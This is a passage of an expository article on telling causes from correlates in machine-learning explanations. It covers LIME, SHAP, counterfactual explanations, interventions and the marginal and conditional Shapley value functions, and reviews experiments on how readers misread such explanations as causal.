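# Telling causes from correlates when explaining a machine-learning prediction

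## What an explanation of a prediction says and what a cause is

A predictive model is a program that learns from past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient has an infection. Most such models are too complicated to follow step by step, so developers attach explanations to the predictions, usually by naming the information that most affected them. That information need not be a cause of the outcome, because a model can predict well from anything correlated with the outcome, and many things are correlated without either one causing the other.

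Suppose a model predicts whether someone earns at least £30,000 a year, and one of its inputs is whether the person rents a penthouse. This input improves the prediction because most people who rent penthouses earn well. But the high pay comes first, and renting a penthouse would not get an employee a raise. Tešić and Hahn (2022) devised this example for an experiment on lay readers, reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They explained the prediction by stating that if a man named Tom had rented a penthouse, the system would have predicted the higher salary.

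That sentence about Tom can be true. Changing the penthouse entry from "no" to "yes" may well push the model's output over the threshold, which makes the penthouse a reason for the prediction but not for the salary. The everyday word "reason" covers both what changed the model's output and what would change the outcome in the world, and people easily confuse the two because both involve causation.

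Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate symbols for a person's true attribute and the value entered into the program. The inputs cause the output because the computer calculates the output from them, and we can know this without knowing the causal relations outside the machine. Outside the machine, the predicted quantity may itself cause the features, as Janzing and colleagues note and as happens in the penthouse example.

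### Features, outcomes and predictions

In tabular data, each row is a case (a person, a loan, a hospital visit) and each column holds one item of information about every case. A *feature* is a column that the model uses as input. The *outcome* is the real-world quantity that the model is meant to predict, here Tom's salary. The *prediction* is the model's output, for instance a 75% probability that Tom earns £30,000 or more. Training adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the outcomes in past cases, regardless of whether the features it relies on are causes or consequences of the outcome.

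Many training procedures penalise complexity, a practice called regularisation. Tešić and Hahn point out that this penalty can shrink the influence of a genuine cause or remove it from the model. A feature's absence from an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it has no effect in the world.

### Attributions

An *attribution* is a number given to each feature for its share in a prediction. Two methods, LIME and SHAP, recur throughout the literature.

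*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's prediction for a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula with only a few features to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they hold only for cases close to the original. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use this list to judge whether the model relied on sensible information. However, sneezing and headache are effects of flu, so stopping them would not cure the infection. Readers already know the direction of causation in this example, but nobody may know it for a less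 familiar feature.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a base value, the prediction one would make knowing none of the features. It then shares out the gap between the base value and the actual prediction. The rule for sharing is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

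φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) stands for the model's prediction when one knows only the features in S, so the square bracket measures how far the prediction moves when feature *i* joins them. The movement depends on what one knew beforehand, and that is why the formula goes through all the sets. The fraction in front is a weight. If one revealed the features in random order, it would be the chance that exactly those in S came before *i*. The Shapley value is thus the average movement over all possible orders.

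Suppose the salary model has two features, a degree and a penthouse, and Tom's colleague Anna has both. The predicted probability of a high salary is 30% when neither feature is known, 45% with only the degree, 70% with only the penthouse, and 75% with both. Revealing the penthouse first moves the prediction by 40 points, and revealing it second moves it by 30, so its attribution is the average, 35. The degree moves the prediction by 15 points if revealed first and 5 if revealed second, so its attribution is 10. The two attributions add up to the 45 points between the base value and Anna's prediction. Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley value adds up in this way, gives nothing to missing features, and never lowers a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Each extra feature doubles the number of feature sets, so software usually approximates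 the Shapley values.

The calculation used the model and a rule for v(S), the *value function*, but not anybody's actual pay. The rule is needed because most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that this rule is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. They also warn that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Janzing and colleagues argue that under one particular rule, a Shapley value does describe the effect of setting the inputs, but they mean the effect on the model's output. Even on their reading, the penthouse's 35 points are a change in the prediction, not in Anna's salary.

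This mistake is harder to notice in a hospital. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post about medical models, describes a patient whom a model flags as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. That high rank shows only that the model relied on blood pressure. A clinician will be tempted to infer that sepsis made the pressure drop, which is plausible and may be right, but the attribution is not evidence for it.

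### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the inputs would have changed the model's output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000. A program finds such an explanation by searching for a small change in some inputs that produces the desired output while the other inputs stay constant.

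The search requires no causal model of the world, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. They compare the model to a person who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn and would not have trusted him had he been born in another month. This is true of the believer, but it doesn't show who deserves trust. They justify leaving out causal models by arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and hard to explain to lay people. An applicant can use the explanation without one, for instance to discover that the bank has the wrong income on file.

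The defence works better for the loan than for the salary. A loan applicant wants a favourable decision, and if the bank follows the model, a real rise in income can bring one, whether or not it also makes the applicant more likely to repay. Tom wants the money itself, so a favourable prediction is no use to him. Even for the loan applicant, the condition about constant inputs needs care, because it describes changing one value in a spreadsheet, and a real change can alter several. Someone who changes jobs for better pay, for example, also resets their years with the current employer.

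### Causal graphs and interventions

Describing what would change the outcome takes some notation that the model does not supply. A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B, and in which no trail of arrows leads back to its starting point. For the salary example, a bare version is

education → salary → penthouse

A *structural causal model* puts an equation behind each variable. As Martin and Haufe (2026) define it in *cc-Shapley*, it consists of the variables, a random noise term for each, and a function that computes each variable from its noise and its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The noise terms are independent of one another. The example needs three equations:

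- education = noise₁
- salary = f(education, noise₂)
- penthouse = g(salary, noise₃)

The right-hand side of each line produces the left-hand side, so one cannot rearrange the line as in ordinary algebra. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside. To work out its consequences, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this means erasing the arrows into X. The intervention do(penthouse = yes) replaces only the last line. The salary line does not contain the penthouse, so everyone's salary stays the same. The intervention do(education = degree) can change salaries because the salary line contains education.

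Observation, by contrast, leaves every equation in place, so someone who sees that Anna rents a penthouse can reason backwards to her salary. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases in which X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after someone sets X to x.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows how far apart the two can lie. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines:

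banana ← deficiency → migraine

She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each probability is 0.1.

Over 1,000 days, Cheryl is deficient on 200 and eats a banana on 180 of those. She also eats one on 80 of the 800 normal days. Of these 260 banana days, about 170 bring a migraine (162 deficient days and 8 normal ones), or 65%. On the 740 days without a banana, she has about 90 migraines, or 12%. Knowing whether she ate a banana at breakfast therefore helps forecast her migraines.

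Now suppose someone hands Cheryl a banana every morning. The arrow from deficiency to banana disappears, so deficient days are no longer overrepresented among banana days. She gets migraines on 90% of the 200 deficient days and 10% of the 800 normal days, which is 260 days out of 1,000, or 26%. If someone takes away all her bananas instead, the probability is still 26%. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a feature as this kind of difference, the expected outcome under one setting of the feature minus the expected outcome under another. For Cheryl's bananas the effect is zero, although the observed gap is 53 percentage points.

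The deficiency is a *confounder*, a common cause of the feature and the outcome. Confounding is only one of the ways a feature can predict an outcome it does not cause. A randomised trial removes confounding by actually carrying out the intervention. A coin flip decides who gets the drug, so the things that normally lead people to take it no longer affect who does.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

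A *direct cause* has an arrow pointing to the outcome. An *indirect cause* influences the outcome only through other variables, called *mediators*. The *total effect* of a feature is the change that intervening on the feature produces in the outcome, through all routes combined.

The routes can have opposite effects. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a contraceptive pill that doctors suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. Its total effect could therefore look harmless in a population where it prevents many pregnancies, while its direct effect still endangered every woman who took it.

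To isolate the direct effect, one holds the mediators still, and Pearl distinguishes two ways of doing so. The *controlled direct effect* fixes the mediator at a chosen level *z* for everyone and compares two settings of the feature:

E[Y | do(X = x, Z = z)] − E[Y | do(X = x*, Z = z)]

For the *natural direct effect*, each person's mediator instead stays at the level it would have had under the old setting x*. For the *natural indirect effect*, the feature stays at x* and only the mediator changes, to the level it would have reached under x. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but aspirin stays at its old level of zero, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is fixed at a positive dose. If aspirin alone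 does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though prescribing the drug cures the patient. With interactions like this, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect.

In linear models, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Suppose a degree raises salary by £2,000 directly and also lifts an employee by one job grade, which is worth another £3,000. The total effect is £5,000. If we delete the column for job grade, the degree still raises salary by £5,000, but the graph has no mediator left, so the whole amount becomes a direct effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that directness is relative to a set of variables. Calling a feature a direct cause means that no other column in the table carries its influence, and someone who measures more variables may later find a mediator.

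Changing an indirect cause can affect the outcome as much as changing a direct one, but attributions may assign the indirect cause little importance. Flaxman and colleagues simulated data in which one feature influences the outcome only through another, trained a tree-based model on the data, and computed SHAP values. The upstream feature received little importance because the mediator already contained all the information needed for the prediction, yet changing the upstream feature would have changed the outcome a great deal. In a second simulation, the outcome caused the feature, as when a high salary leads someone to live in a penthouse. That feature ranked high, although changing it would not have affected the outcome.

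## What readers conclude from a predictive explanation

A high-ranking feature that has no effect on the outcome does little harm if the reader treats it only as a predictor. Tešić and Hahn tested whether lay readers do this in two online experiments about the salary of someone named Tom. Other researchers have measured what people infer about the model itself and whether attributions change their beliefs about the people it describes. Large experiments on how people read reports of scientific studies are relevant only by analogy, because they involve no explanations of AI predictions.

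### Advising Tom

In the first experiment, 93 adults from the UK and Ireland imagined that Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked them for advice. They considered nine factors. An advanced degree and the sector Tom works in plausibly affect pay, an office plant and a smart watch are plausibly unrelated to it, and expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse are more likely to result from good pay than to cause it. The other two were hours of sleep and regular skiing trips.

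Tešić and Hahn randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The control group (30 people) heard nothing about AI. The prediction group (31) read that an AI system used the nine factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group (32) read the same prediction and also saw a counterfactual explanation for every factor. For the plant, they read that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

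All participants then rated each factor from 0 to 100 on two main questions. The expectation question was whether employees with the factor would also have a higher salary. The action question was whether the participant would recommend the factor to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Some action questions added that Tom had the necessary time and money, so that a lack of either would not decide the answer. Someone who understands the penthouse example should rate the penthouse high on expectation and low on action.

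The explanation group gave higher action ratings than either the control group or the prediction group (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The control and prediction groups' action ratings did not differ detectably (p = 0.74). Expectation ratings differed between the control group and both AI groups, but not detectably between the prediction and explanation groups (p = 0.36). Hearing that an AI system used a factor changed people's view of how well that factor predicts salary, and the counterfactual explanation had no measurable further effect on that view. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanation changed beliefs about causes, because a change in perceived predictive power cannot account for the extra willingness to act.

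That conclusion relies partly on the researchers finding no difference between two groups of about 30 people, and a modest difference can easily go undetected in groups that small. The effect was also small. Group membership was associated with 3% of the variation in answers (eta squared = 0.03), and Tešić and Hahn describe the experiment as underpowered. For the degree and the sector, the three groups' action ratings did not differ detectably (p = 0.12), possibly because those ratings were already high. The difference came from the other seven factors, which people had less reason to regard as causes.

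### Why a counterfactual sounds like a cause

People ordinarily use counterfactuals to express causes. Tešić and Hahn describe an earlier experiment about a runner who sprains an ankle, takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and loses the race. People blame the painkiller more for the loss when they know of an alternative without this side effect than when the alternative would also have caused fatigue. Because they judge causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise, a counterfactual statement readily suggests a cause to them.

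The explanations about Tom have the same form, and a reader who overlooks the words "the AI system would have predicted" will take them as claims about his actual salary. Readers may also make this mistake because Tom has asked for advice, and people usually assume that information given in reply to a request is relevant to it. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

### A corrective note

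The second experiment had 271 participants in six groups of about 45. Three groups repeated the first experiment, and the other three also read a note about correlation and causation. In the explanation group, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were about those correlations. Participants saw the note on its own page and again before the questions.

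Among participants who saw no note, the explanation group again had the highest action ratings, and its expectation ratings again did not differ detectably from the prediction group's (p = 0.31). This time the prediction group's action ratings also differed from the control group's (p = 0.02), so a prediction without an explanation may sometimes change people's advice.

The note lowered the explanation group's action ratings (p = 0.01) to a level not detectably different from the prediction group's. It had no detectable effect on the expectation ratings, or on the action ratings of people who had seen no explanation. It therefore seems to have corrected the causal reading without making people doubt that the factors predict salary. However, the note reappeared just before the question it was meant to influence, and a disclaimer at the bottom of a real report would be much easier to overlook.

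Both experiments used the same familiar subject. Tešić and Hahn expect at least as large an effect in unfamiliar areas, where people have weaker beliefs, but they did not test this. They also invented the explanations. Participants learned that any one of nine changes, including buying a plant, would have changed the prediction, and few real systems would produce such a list. Every explanation mentioned a single factor, and Tešić and Hahn suggest that explanations combining several might influence causal beliefs less, since people tend to find simple explanations more persuasive. Finally, recommending a penthouse to an imaginary friend has no real consequences, so the ratings are better evidence of a shift in belief than of how people would act.

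### Reading too much into the model

Even readers who distinguish the model from the world can misunderstand the model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). A feature importance chart ranked the measurements by how much the model relied on them overall. A decision surface mapped how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary. The other two were counterfactual explanations and the model's own formula or decision tree.

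For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. The importance chart, for example, shows that a model relies on BMI and insulin, but not whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk. The correct answer to the statement that raising them would raise the predicted risk was therefore "cannot infer".

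Participants did much better on what the explanations contained than on what they left out. They judged the settled statement correctly 85% of the time for the decision surface, 68% for the importance chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the formula or tree. On the open statements, their best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, hardly above the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but the average participant chose it less than twice.

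Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion from an importance chart, the formula or the tree were also more confident than those who saw that they could not draw one. Xuan and colleagues argue from results like these that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading, but their data only partly support this. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than importance charts and decision surfaces and led to fewer unfounded conclusions, which is consistent with the argument. But the formula and the tree were just as hard to understand as counterfactuals, and in the researchers' regression they did not lead to detectably fewer unfounded conclusions than the two easy formats.

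Counterfactuals did best here, although they misled the people who advised Tom. The two studies tested different mistakes. Xuan and colleagues asked whether readers wrongly took the features in a counterfactual to be the most important ones in the model, and a reader can avoid that mistake but still believe that a penthouse raises pay. They did not measure causal beliefs about disease.

### How attributions change beliefs

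Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied beliefs about the world, using LIME explanations and real money. Their 607 participants played an investment game in which they could keep ten units of money or lend them to a borrower. The investor's money doubled if the borrower repaid and was lost otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their repayment decisions in an earlier study. Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, including gender, patience, competitiveness and agreeableness.

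The investors first made ten decisions alone. They then made twenty with the help of a model that predicted whether the borrower would repay and was correct about 70% of the time. Half of the investors saw only the predictions. The other half also saw LIME attributions, shown as green bars for traits that counted towards repayment and red bars for traits that counted against it. At the end, everyone decided again about the original ten borrowers without any help. The investors didn't find out how their investments had turned out until the experiment was over, so they could not use the outcomes to learn which traits mattered.

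LIME gave competitiveness the longest bars, mostly as evidence against repayment, followed by patience and gender. While the bars were visible, investors weighed these traits more heavily than investors who saw only predictions. A one-standard-deviation rise in competitiveness lowered the chance of an investment by a further 7.9 percentage points. Investors who saw the bars also overrode the model more often, in 27.8% of cases compared with 22.6%, although they thought it about equally accurate. Bauer and colleagues see this as a benefit because the explanations drew attention from the prediction to the information behind it.

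Part of the change lasted. When the same investors returned to the original borrowers without the model, they still gave more weight to competitiveness, patience and gender than they had at the start. Most had initially relied heavily on agreeableness, but LIME gave it little importance. They relied on it less while they could see the bars, then went back to their old view. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, meaning that people keep the parts of an explanation that fit what they already believe. To check this, they compared investors who had initially ranked agreeableness first with everyone else. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. The lasting changes occurred mainly among people who believed the model was right at least 75% of the time.

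These investors were not necessarily making a causal mistake. To choose between borrowers, an investor only needs to know which traits go with repayment, not whether a borrower who became more patient would repay more often. The experiment does show that people form beliefs about other people from attributions, and Bauer and colleagues worry about how this affects stereotypes when one of the features is gender. It doesn't show whether a LIME or SHAP chart also makes readers think that changing a feature would change the outcome. Of the experiments described so far, only Tešić and Hahn's measured that belief, and they used counterfactual explanations.

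### What readers of research do

Experiments on scientific reporting are much larger, and some measure causal interpretation directly. Myint et al. (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, quizzed students in an online data analysis course. The students had just learned to distinguish types of analysis, including causal and inferential analysis. Inferential analysis establishes only that an association holds in a wider population. The quiz described a survey in which smoking and lung cancer were strongly related. A random half of the students also read a sentence attributing the relationship to carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

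This sentence added no data, but it almost doubled the share of students who called the analysis causal. Among the 5,088 students who chose between inferential, causal, predictive and mechanistic, the share rose from 16.6% to 31.8%. In a later run of the course, with 437 students, it was 14.3% without the sentence and 34.2% with it. Smoking does cause lung cancer, so some students may have answered from what they knew about smoking rather than from the description of the survey. Myint et al. acknowledge that a less familiar example would probably have shown a smaller effect.

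Explanations of predictions don't usually include a mechanism, but readers can often supply one, as a clinician can for low blood pressure and sepsis. If a plausible mechanism makes an association look like causal evidence, experts may be prone to mistaking correlates for causes because they know so many mechanisms. This is a conjecture, since the quiz study did not test experts.

In August 2026, Isch, Dörr and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* with 1,105 American graduates. Participants read abstracts of real social science studies that had measured everything at a single point in time, a design that generally cannot support causal claims. Some read the original abstract, which used causal language, and others read a version rewritten to describe only associations. Others read the original with a note that the study could not establish causality on its own, either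 with or without critical comments labelled as AI feedback. *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the paper's abstract, and the news site Silicon Canals reports the results for each group.

The researchers measured causal interpretation in three ways:

- **Judging the evidence.** Participants rated whether the study provided causal evidence. The note, the rewriting and the AI feedback all lowered agreement, but on average people still leaned towards agreeing.
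- **Summarising the study.** Of those who read the original, 71.3% wrote a summary in causal terms. The note brought this down to 64.2%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The AI feedback reduced it to 59.4% and the rewriting to 49.6%, so about half the readers of a purely associational text still described a cause.
- **Predicting the effect of a change.** Participants judged whether changing one variable would change the other. None of the three versions made a detectable difference to their answers.

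The last measure resembles the action question about Tom, where Tešić and Hahn's note worked. One likely reason for the difference is that the abstracts had barely changed anyone's beliefs, so a note had little to correct. A separate group gave its opinions before and after reading an abstract, and the answers differed only slightly. Tešić and Hahn also repeated their note before the questions, which may also have helped. The summaries are still a reason for caution about disclaimers, because people who have read one may correctly answer that a study is not causal evidence and then describe its finding as a cause to someone else.

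Changing a single word may not help much either. Busch (2026) reports in *Correlation or causation?* that researchers at Arizona State University compared three ways of describing a supposed connection between Tylenol and autism. People agreed at similar rates that there was "a mere link", that Tylenol "increases risk" and that it "causes" autism, except that participants with a college degree were less likely to accept "causes". The researchers had expected agreement to fall from the first wording to the third.

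*Hedges, mottes, and baileys* replaced causal words in abstracts of fictional studies with ambiguous ones, such as "causes" with "predicts", and left the policy recommendations unchanged. It found that the ambiguous wording can make a study seem better and more relevant to policy. An explanation that calls a feature a "predictor" and then advises the user to change it may benefit from the same ambiguity.

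Language models are also prone to this mistake, which matters when people use them to describe attributions in prose. Isch and colleagues had GPT-4.1 summarise the abstracts from their experiment. According to Silicon Canals, 89.8% of its summaries of the associational versions contained causal claims. In a follow-up with five models, including newer ones, a prompt that asked for caution reduced the average rate to 5%. Such prompts had a much larger effect on the models than the note had on human readers.

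### Experts who publish the inference

The people in these experiments were mostly lay readers, but specialists can also read too much into explanations. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, 56 of them from leading journals. They judged that roughly 77 of the papers (about 42.5%) treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, not just about the model. For instance, Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda argued that SHAP values reveal what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and used them to recommend actions to managers.

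This figure describes what researchers wrote, and Wang and colleagues counted claims about the data in general, including non-causal ones. Explanation software may not be the main cause of overstatement. Isch and colleagues found causal language in the titles or abstracts of 46% of 194,631 social science articles based on data from a single point in time, so researchers evidently overstate their findings without using SHAP. The two percentages come from different fields and different definitions of overstatement, so their closeness means little.

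The inference would matter less if attributions usually matched the data. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated datasets, so they knew exactly how each feature affected the outcome. They trained models on the data, computed SHAP and LIME explanations, and compared these with the true effects in two respects. *Direction alignment* is the extent to which an explanation correctly shows whether changing a feature raises or lowers the outcome. *Strength alignment* is the extent to which it ranks the features correctly by importance.

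On average the explanations did reasonably well, but they varied widely, and some were badly wrong even though the model predicted accurately. A researcher with a single real dataset has no true answer to compare with, so they cannot tell whether their explanation is one of the bad ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. An inaccurate model has not captured the relationships in the data, so its explanation is unlikely to describe them. Even an accurate model may not have captured them, because a different formula can predict equally well.

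For example, suppose an employer pays £3,000 for every year of work experience and £1,000 for every year with the company, and almost everyone in the data has spent their whole career there. The two features are then nearly identical, and a model could learn any of the formulas in this table.

| Formula (in £1,000s) | Ten years' experience, all at the company | Ten years' experience, newly hired |
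|---|---|---|
| 3 × experience + 1 × company years (true) | 40 | 30 |
| 1 × experience + 3 × company years | 40 | 10 |
| 5 × experience − 1 × company years | 40 | 50 |

All three formulas are almost equally accurate on the existing staff, but an explanation of the second would rank the features in the wrong order, and an explanation of the third would suggest that staying with the company lowers pay. The errors show up only when someone's company years no longer correspond to their experience, such as after a job change. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, correlation between features was also the main source of misleading explanations, while other complications in the data had little practical effect.

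Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate but different models the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Wang and colleagues use it to check explanations by training several models of about the same accuracy, explaining each one, and comparing the attributions. In the simulations, attributions that agreed more closely tended to be closer to the truth, especially in how they ranked the features by importance. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. The pay example shows why, since its three formulas make the same predictions for the existing staff but assign different values to company years.

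The check is more useful when the models disagree. If two accurate models rank the features differently, at least one of the rankings must be wrong about the data, and a researcher should not publish either as a finding. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. Agreement doesn't show which way causation runs, since a hundred accurate salary models might all give the penthouse a high attribution.

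## First step, settling which question the explanation answers

Before choosing a method, the writer of an explanation has to find out what the reader is asking. Some readers want to know what the model computes from its inputs. Others want to know which columns carry information about the outcome, whether or not this model uses them. Tom wants a raise, so he needs to know what would change the outcome. A high attribution for the penthouse correctly shows what the salary model relies on, but it doesn't help Tom.

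*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, simulates a company that predicts which customers will renew their subscriptions. Customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, because people who need the product use it heavily and report its faults. The finance department only wants to forecast revenue, so it can use this pattern as it is. A second team wants to increase renewals, and if it read the same SHAP chart as advice, it would conclude that more bugs lead to more renewals. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal less likely.

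### Five ways for a feature to be irrelevant

Defining when a feature does not matter at all is easier than defining how much it matters. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use this to separate five meanings of "importance", each with its own definition of an irrelevant feature. In the formulas below, Xⱼ is the feature, X₋ⱼ is all the other features, Y is the outcome and f is the model.

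A feature is *functionally* irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it:

f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every possible input x

Here g is some function that does not take the feature as an input, so changing only that feature does not change the output. If a bank removes the income column before training, income is functionally irrelevant to its model, even though income still helps predict who will repay.

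*Marginal* irrelevance is about the data and not the model. Someone who learns the feature and nothing else has no reason to change their expectations about the outcome:

P(Y | Xⱼ) = P(Y)

Suppose a stairwell lamp has two switches and is lit when exactly one of them is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. But flipping either switch always changes the lamp, and the two positions together determine whether it is on. A developer who screens columns one at a time for correlation with the outcome would discard both switches.

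*Conditional* irrelevance means that the feature adds nothing once one knows all the others:

P(Y | Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ) = P(Y | X₋ⱼ)

Suppose a table contains the same temperature reading twice, and the model outputs the average of the two columns. Each column is conditionally irrelevant because the other holds the same number. Functionally, both matter, since changing either one from 0 to 2 while the other stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. Conditional irrelevance applies to only one column at a time, so a developer who deletes both columns because each is irrelevant loses the temperature.

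*Risk-based* irrelevance means that the best achievable predictions are just as good without the feature. "Risk" is the average penalty for prediction errors. If R* is the lowest risk that any model of a chosen type can reach, and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest it can reach without the feature, the condition is

R*₋ⱼ = R*

Practitioners estimate this by retraining the model without the column and comparing the errors. The result depends on how errors are penalized. Suppose commission pay leaves the average salary unchanged but spreads salaries further apart. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average, so the pay scheme is irrelevant in this sense, even though it changes a person's chances of a very high salary. The result also depends on the type of model. If the outcome is the square of one column and a second column contains that square, the second column adds no information, but a linear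 model predicts worse without it.

Finally, a feature is *causally* irrelevant if setting it from outside never changes the probabilities of the outcome:

P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x′)) for all x and x′

Cheryl's bananas are causally irrelevant to her migraines but marginally relevant, because they help to forecast the migraines. Conversely, a degree is causally relevant to salary but conditionally irrelevant if it raises salary only by lifting an employee's job grade and the table includes the grade. A developer who finds that the model works equally well without the degree column therefore has not learned whether getting a degree raises salary.

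Under some conditions, though, an answer in one sense settles another. Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal and causal irrelevance coincide when the feature is assigned at random and the assignment covers every value of interest. Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide if the chosen type of model can represent the true probabilities and only the true probabilities minimise the penalty. Squared error fails this test because a model can minimise it by getting only the average right. The proof that functional and conditional irrelevance coincide requires that the model reproduce the outcome exactly, with no noise, that no feature be predictable with certainty from the others, and that the function be reasonably smooth. If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but the lamp example shows that the reverse does not follow.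 An ordinary table of customers or patients has noisy outcomes and columns that nobody assigned at random, so the writer usually cannot rely on the first or third of these results.

### Two sets of Shapley values for one prediction

With Shapley values, the choice of question enters through the value function v(S), the rule for predicting when only the features in S are known. A *marginal Shapley value* fills in the unknown features from their overall distribution. A *conditional Shapley value* fills them in from their distribution among cases that share the known values. In symbols, with x_S for the known values and X_rest for the unknown features:

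- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

In a small example, columns A and B contain only zeros and ones and agree in 90% of rows. Out of 100 rows, 45 have a one in both columns, 45 have a zero in both, 5 have a one only in A, and 5 have a one only in B. The model outputs A and ignores B. We want to explain why it outputs 1 for a row in which both columns are 1.

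When neither column is known, the expected output is 0.50. When A is known, it is 1.00, with or without B. The two value functions disagree only about the case in which B alone is known. The marginal one takes A from the whole table regardless of B, so it gives 0.50. The conditional one takes A only from the 50 rows where B is 1, and A is 1 in 45 of those, so it gives 0.90. Each Shapley value is the average of what a column adds when revealed first and when revealed second:

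| | Revealed first | Revealed second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, marginal | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | **0.50** |
| B, marginal | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 | **0** |
| A, conditional | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10 | **0.30** |
| B, conditional | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 | **0.20** |

Both pairs add up to 0.50, the gap between the base value and the prediction, so neither contains an arithmetic error. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for the credit that the conditional version moves to an unused column. When a linear model uses only one of two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the unused feature receives ρβx/2, where ρ is the correlation between the features, β is the coefficient of the used feature and x is the value of the unused one. Recoding the zeros in our example as −1 turns the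 model into 0.5 + 0.5A and gives a correlation of 0.8, so B receives 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.20, as in the table. B would receive 0.25, the same as A, if the columns always agreed, and nothing if they were independent, in which case the two versions would be identical.

The same thing happens with real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people. When BMI was included in the explanation, it received conditional credit although it was not an input to the model, and the other features' shares shrank.

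Despite its name, a conditional Shapley value can give credit to a feature that is conditionally irrelevant. Suppose the outcome is A. B is marginally relevant, so it adds 0.40 when revealed first, but it is conditionally irrelevant given A, so it adds 0 when revealed after A. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. Raskutti and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated chains of causes, where only the last link mattered for prediction once it was known. A Shapley measure of each feature's contribution to accuracy still gave credit to the earlier links. That is an error if one wants to know which columns the model can do without, but the earlier links did influence the outcome.

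### The dispute over the two versions

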